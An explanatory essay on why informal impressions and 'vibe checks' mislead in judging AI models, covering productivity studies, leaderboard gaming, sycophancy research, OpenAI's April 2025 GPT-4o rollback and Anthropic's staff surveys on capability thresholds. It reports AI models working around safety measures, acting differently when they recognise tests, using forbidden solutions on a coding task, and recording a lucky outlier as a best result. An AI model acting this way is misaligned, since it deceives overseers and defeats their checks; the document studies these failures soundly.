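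The same pattern appears across studies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that the largest gains, which users and vendors reported, were about 70 percentage points above the lowest independent measurements. Some of that gap exists because the studies measured different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) also found that studies of perceived productivity were more consistently positive than studies using objective measures.

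It is a mistake to treat satisfaction with a tool as a measure of how much time it saves, because people can have other good reasons to like it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, although around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. They may like it because it makes their work less tedious.

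Random assignment and a record of how long each task took exposed this error in the 2025 trial. Blinding can't fix it, because developers know whether they are using AI. Experience didn't fix it either, since many participants had already used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that applied a similar approach to comparing models. Participants received either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the performance the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured the program's speed, so the result didn't depend on how helpful participants found the model.

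### Style mistaken for substance

In 2023, developers were training small, freely available models on answers copied from ChatGPT, and some announced that their models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built several such imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and were impressed at first. They had about 70 paid raters blindly compare the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

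Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge, the larger version of the underlying model fell from 20 to 15 after training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's manner. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the models used lists and summaries in much the same places as ChatGPT. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the best imitation produced a neat overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

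This comparison was already blind and had far more trials than a typical vibe check. More raters of the same kind would only have measured the same mistaken preference more precisely. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert judges and harder prompts. These models are obsolete, but the example still matters because current models' mistakes are usually rarer and harder for non-experts to spot.

Votes on Chatbot Arena have a similar weakness, though researchers disagree about how much of it is an error. A 2024 analysis of the votes adjusted the site's ranking for the length and formatting of answers. The order changed, but the adjustment couldn't show whether voters had been swayed by appearances or had rightly preferred clearer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) extends this work to about 137,000 votes on 116 models at Compar:IA, a similar site in French. It measures formatting, length and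 language together, and finds that many of their links with votes overlap. This overlap makes it hard to tell which feature voters are responding to, and harder still to tell whether they should be.

People don't always prefer longer answers. *SocialArena* (2026) asked people to compare short role-playing answers using detailed criteria and to explain each choice in writing. The winner was longer in 51% of comparisons, which is close to chance. But the answers differed little in length, so it's unclear how much the criteria or the written explanations helped.

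AI companies can also exploit the voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few of them, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Every score includes some luck, so the best of ten is likely to be a lucky one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to make one of two equally good models look clearly better. Experiments on the site showed that the tactic could help even when the versions were identical. Karpathy also accused companies of collecting users' prompts and training their models on the rankings. More votes on each version would reduce the luck, but companies could still report selectively unless every result were published.

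Some important differences between models have little to do with style and are hard to notice in conversation. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests what models do when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported a figure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These percentages leave out the questions each model got right, so they don't measure how often either model is wrong overall.

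These numbers suggest that a short chat would seldom reveal this difference, though Artificial Analysis didn't test that. Suppose a user asks each model ten factual questions, and each can answer nine correctly. On average, Astra would give 0.59 wrong answers and Argon 0.04. The user would usually see one confident mistake at most, and would recognise it only by checking. Argon would probably reply "I don't know" to the tenth question, which might make it seem the weaker model. To find the difference, a person needs many questions with known answers, including plenty that the models can't answer.

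### Judges outmatched by the model

Even careful experts may struggle to compare two models that both outperform them at a task. Goedecke, a weak chess player, illustrates this with chess in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*. If there were no objective measure of chess ability, he would be impressed while computers improved from laughably bad to beating him every time. Programs from the early 1980s would already beat him, so progress would then seem to him to have stopped, even though modern programs have about twice their rating.

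He thinks conversation works the same way. People can easily tell when someone less intelligent has missed the point, but when someone more intelligent says something baffling, they can't easily tell whether it is insight or nonsense. So if language models kept improving at a steady rate, progress would seem rapid to users until the models reached their own level, and then it would seem to level off. Users would get the same impression if the models had really stopped improving, so the impression is poor evidence either way.

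Goedecke's example is GPT-5, which disappointed most people at launch. Three months later, he had concluded that it was very strong at long coding tasks, and he preferred GPT-5-Codex, a version designed for coding, for that work. It was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, in his experience, solved more of the hard problems. His later verdict is also one person's impression, though it draws on months of real work. Disappointed expectations and dislike of GPT-5's tone could also explain some of the early reaction.

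Chess ratings come from game results, so a person can learn which chess program is stronger without understanding its moves. Similarly, someone can run a model's code to see whether it works, or check a solution they could never have found. A judge who is weaker than the models can still compare them fairly on problems with known answers, as long as the problems are hard enough to separate the models.

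Many tasks offer no such check. If two models each propose a business strategy, a judge who can't tell which is sounder gains little from hiding the models' names or reading a hundred more proposals. Goedecke gives a model a problem he is working on himself, so that he understands it well enough to assess the result. This takes so much time that, when he wrote the essay, he was still deciding whether to try Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1-Codex at all.

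## Judging safety by impression

Nearly every answer helps a person compare the quality of two models, but a harmful response might turn up only once in thousands of conversations, so someone who chats with a model for an afternoon may learn almost nothing about its safety. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had caught rare cases of its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety measures, which a few people chatting with the model would probably have missed.

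### Rare failures

If someone runs n independent trials that represent real use and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

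Fifty conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate near 6%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Even that rate matters for a popular product, since a model that has 10 million conversations a day would fail in 1,000 of them. Yet someone who had fifty conversations with it would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no failures.

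The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and casual prompts usually don't. People trying a new model tend to ask for jokes, code or drawings. A dangerous failure may occur only when the user is distressed, the conversation is very long, or the model has access to a company's files.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, which weakens formal evals too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't mention the difference. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said it was becoming hard to tell whether a model was well behaved or only responding to the test. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind was less worried,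 because he thought models were probably recognising wording that artificial tests share. If he is right, an ordinary conversation may have an advantage over a formal eval, as long as the tester doesn't begin with a stock question about harming people.

### Harms that people enjoy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is hard to judge by impression for another reason. People like it, so it can be common and still escape notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using hypothetical situations and the other live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

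People still prefer flattery when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So asking people which model they like may give a different answer from asking which one helps them.

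Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared such ratings with benchmark results. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions: an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. On a benchmark where a user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

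The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, so the ratings did not detectably reflect a 51-point fall in accuracy under pressure.

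Participants had little chance to notice the fall, because they were discussing opinions and emails, which, like many everyday conversations, have no single right answer. Sycophancy did not make the finished emails detectably worse, so the harm depends on what people use a model for. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship.

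### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company had tested the update with evals of maths, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evals mostly tested whether the model might help malicious users. It also had evals for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff gave the model their usual vibe check, and the company then ran a small A/B test.

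OpenAI's evals of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release eval for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their unease. It had to weigh the testers' vague worry against the good results, and it decided to launch the update.

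OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then tested the result partly by whether users liked it, so the test favoured the same flaw that the training did.

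The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to let qualitative signs of behaviour problems block future launches, even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy evals to its release process.

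Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting evals and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That suggests trusting expert testers more, but this is a single case, and it is well known because it went badly. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers feel that an update is slightly off when it turns out to be fine.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers express a vague worry about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that prompts a worry then has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, chance of a serious fault, up from 10%. Most worries would still be false alarms, so scrapping every update that prompted one would be wasteful. But a 31% chance justifies delaying the update for a few days while staff read more conversations.

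The other lesson is to turn impressions into evals, which a company can rerun on every later version. Tests for sycophancy already existed, including one that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made that work part of its launch process. An eval might well have caught the sycophancy that the company missed.

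Still, an eval covers only what its designers had in mind. One part of the 2023 test, for example, checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it. A model could pass this and still encourage an angry person to act rashly. A tester's unease could also be the first sign of a fault that nobody has named yet. OpenAI needed to delay the launch because of its testers' unease, then find conversations that explained it and write a test for the behavior they showed.

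### What open-ended testing can find

Anthropic tested its models on a coding task that asks them to make a program run as fast as possible within certain rules. Staff who read transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 by hand found that it had used forbidden solutions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an automated review then found the newer model breaking the same rules. Measuring only the finished program's speed might not have revealed this, since a forbidden solution can be fast.

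Open-ended testing can also show what a high score leaves out. On a multiple-choice virology test, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to red-team the model, probing it freely for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but they encountered sycophancy, overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were promising.

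Informal impressions are much better evidence for raising an alarm than for declaring a model safe. If a tester finds a dangerous answer, other people can read it and try to reproduce it, and one confirmed case proves that the failure is possible. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the tester would have noticed a problem. False reassurance can also do more harm, because it can expose millions of people to a harmful product, whereas a false alarm usually just wastes some time.

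Anthropic was right not to rely only on what its biology experts thought of the model. It also ran a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols contained 6.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided it would be concerned if the average fell below 1.8.

A company could also measure how often its testers miss faults. Steve suggested checking an eval by putting a known fault back into the product, and the same method would work for people. If testers missed half of the faults a colleague had planted, their approval of the next model would be weak evidence that it was safe.

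### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026, Anthropic used staff impressions to help decide that a model was below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company had promised stronger safeguards. A model would reach this threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company was concerned that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working.

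Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated evals that Anthropic used to rule this out. On the program-speed task, for instance, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, whom it asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it.

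Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic published the result that none of the 16 believed the model could be such a replacement.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey, which that section relied on, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, none would have chosen a higher answer, and the result would have looked just as reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

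METR also doubted that staff could judge the question accurately, because developers in its earlier trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. In the Opus 4.6 survey, people's estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Real differences between jobs may explain some of that range, but it gives little reason to think the estimates are precise.

METR considered other weaknesses minor, including the small sample. The survey's title mentioned the safety level it was meant to rule out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so the follow-up could move the total in only one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But one of the five never directly said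 that the chance was below 50%, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

Better questions would not have solved every problem. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research. That would not be full automation, but it could still greatly accelerate AI progress.

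METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it released the model, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the way Anthropic reached it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

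Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had made a similar objection about the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic would rule out the threshold for that model if most of the surveyed staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put its productivity benefit below threefold. Greenblatt argued that even a quarter of them thinking it could do the job would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. He agreed with Anthropic's verdict, but largely because of evidence outside the system card. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no passing mark in advance, and the five people who at first gave worrying answers were 31% of the sample.

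Mowshowitz objected to asking whether the model had more than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold. He thought a 10% chance was enough to require the stronger safeguards. This is the better standard for a safety decision, because a company that thinks a danger is unlikely hasn't ruled it out. He still thought it was correct to release the model.

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear. The company argues that studying AI's effect on real work inside Anthropic could eventually be more accurate than using a fixed set of tasks. It deliberately surveyed people besides the heaviest users and considered the weaknesses they reported, such as the model's difficulty revising its plans and keeping track of large codebases.

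Anthropic also took the two precautions that crossing the threshold would have required. The security standard was already in place, and the company prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The survey result therefore mattered less than if the release had depended on it.

### How Anthropic judged later models

Staff impressions remained central to the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By then, Anthropic had adopted a higher threshold, roughly the ability to replace all its research staff or to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't question the respondents further this time, though it suspected this would have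 lowered the numbers.

The verdict rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing their research. The system card describes some of the failures behind this judgement. In one, Mythos Preview repeatedly reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as its new best result. Outsiders can see from such examples what kind of weakness Anthropic had in mind, but not how common these failures are, because Anthropic selected the examples to illustrate its conclusion.

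Anthropic also combined many benchmark scores into a single measure of progress. By that measure, its models appeared to be improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point used for comparison. The company attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research, another judgement that outsiders couldn't easily check. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that its assessments of ability increasingly rely on subjective judgement.

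Anthropic reached similar verdicts that summer. In June, it rated Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff.

By November, the verdict was harder to defend. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that decisions about whether a new model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds were still "a function of vibes". He thinks these decisions are usually good, but he disputed the finding that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold for automated research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. In April, Anthropic's example of dramatic acceleration had been a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's main estimate is just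 under that and its upper figure is well over it, so Anthropic still had to make a judgement even with a measurement.
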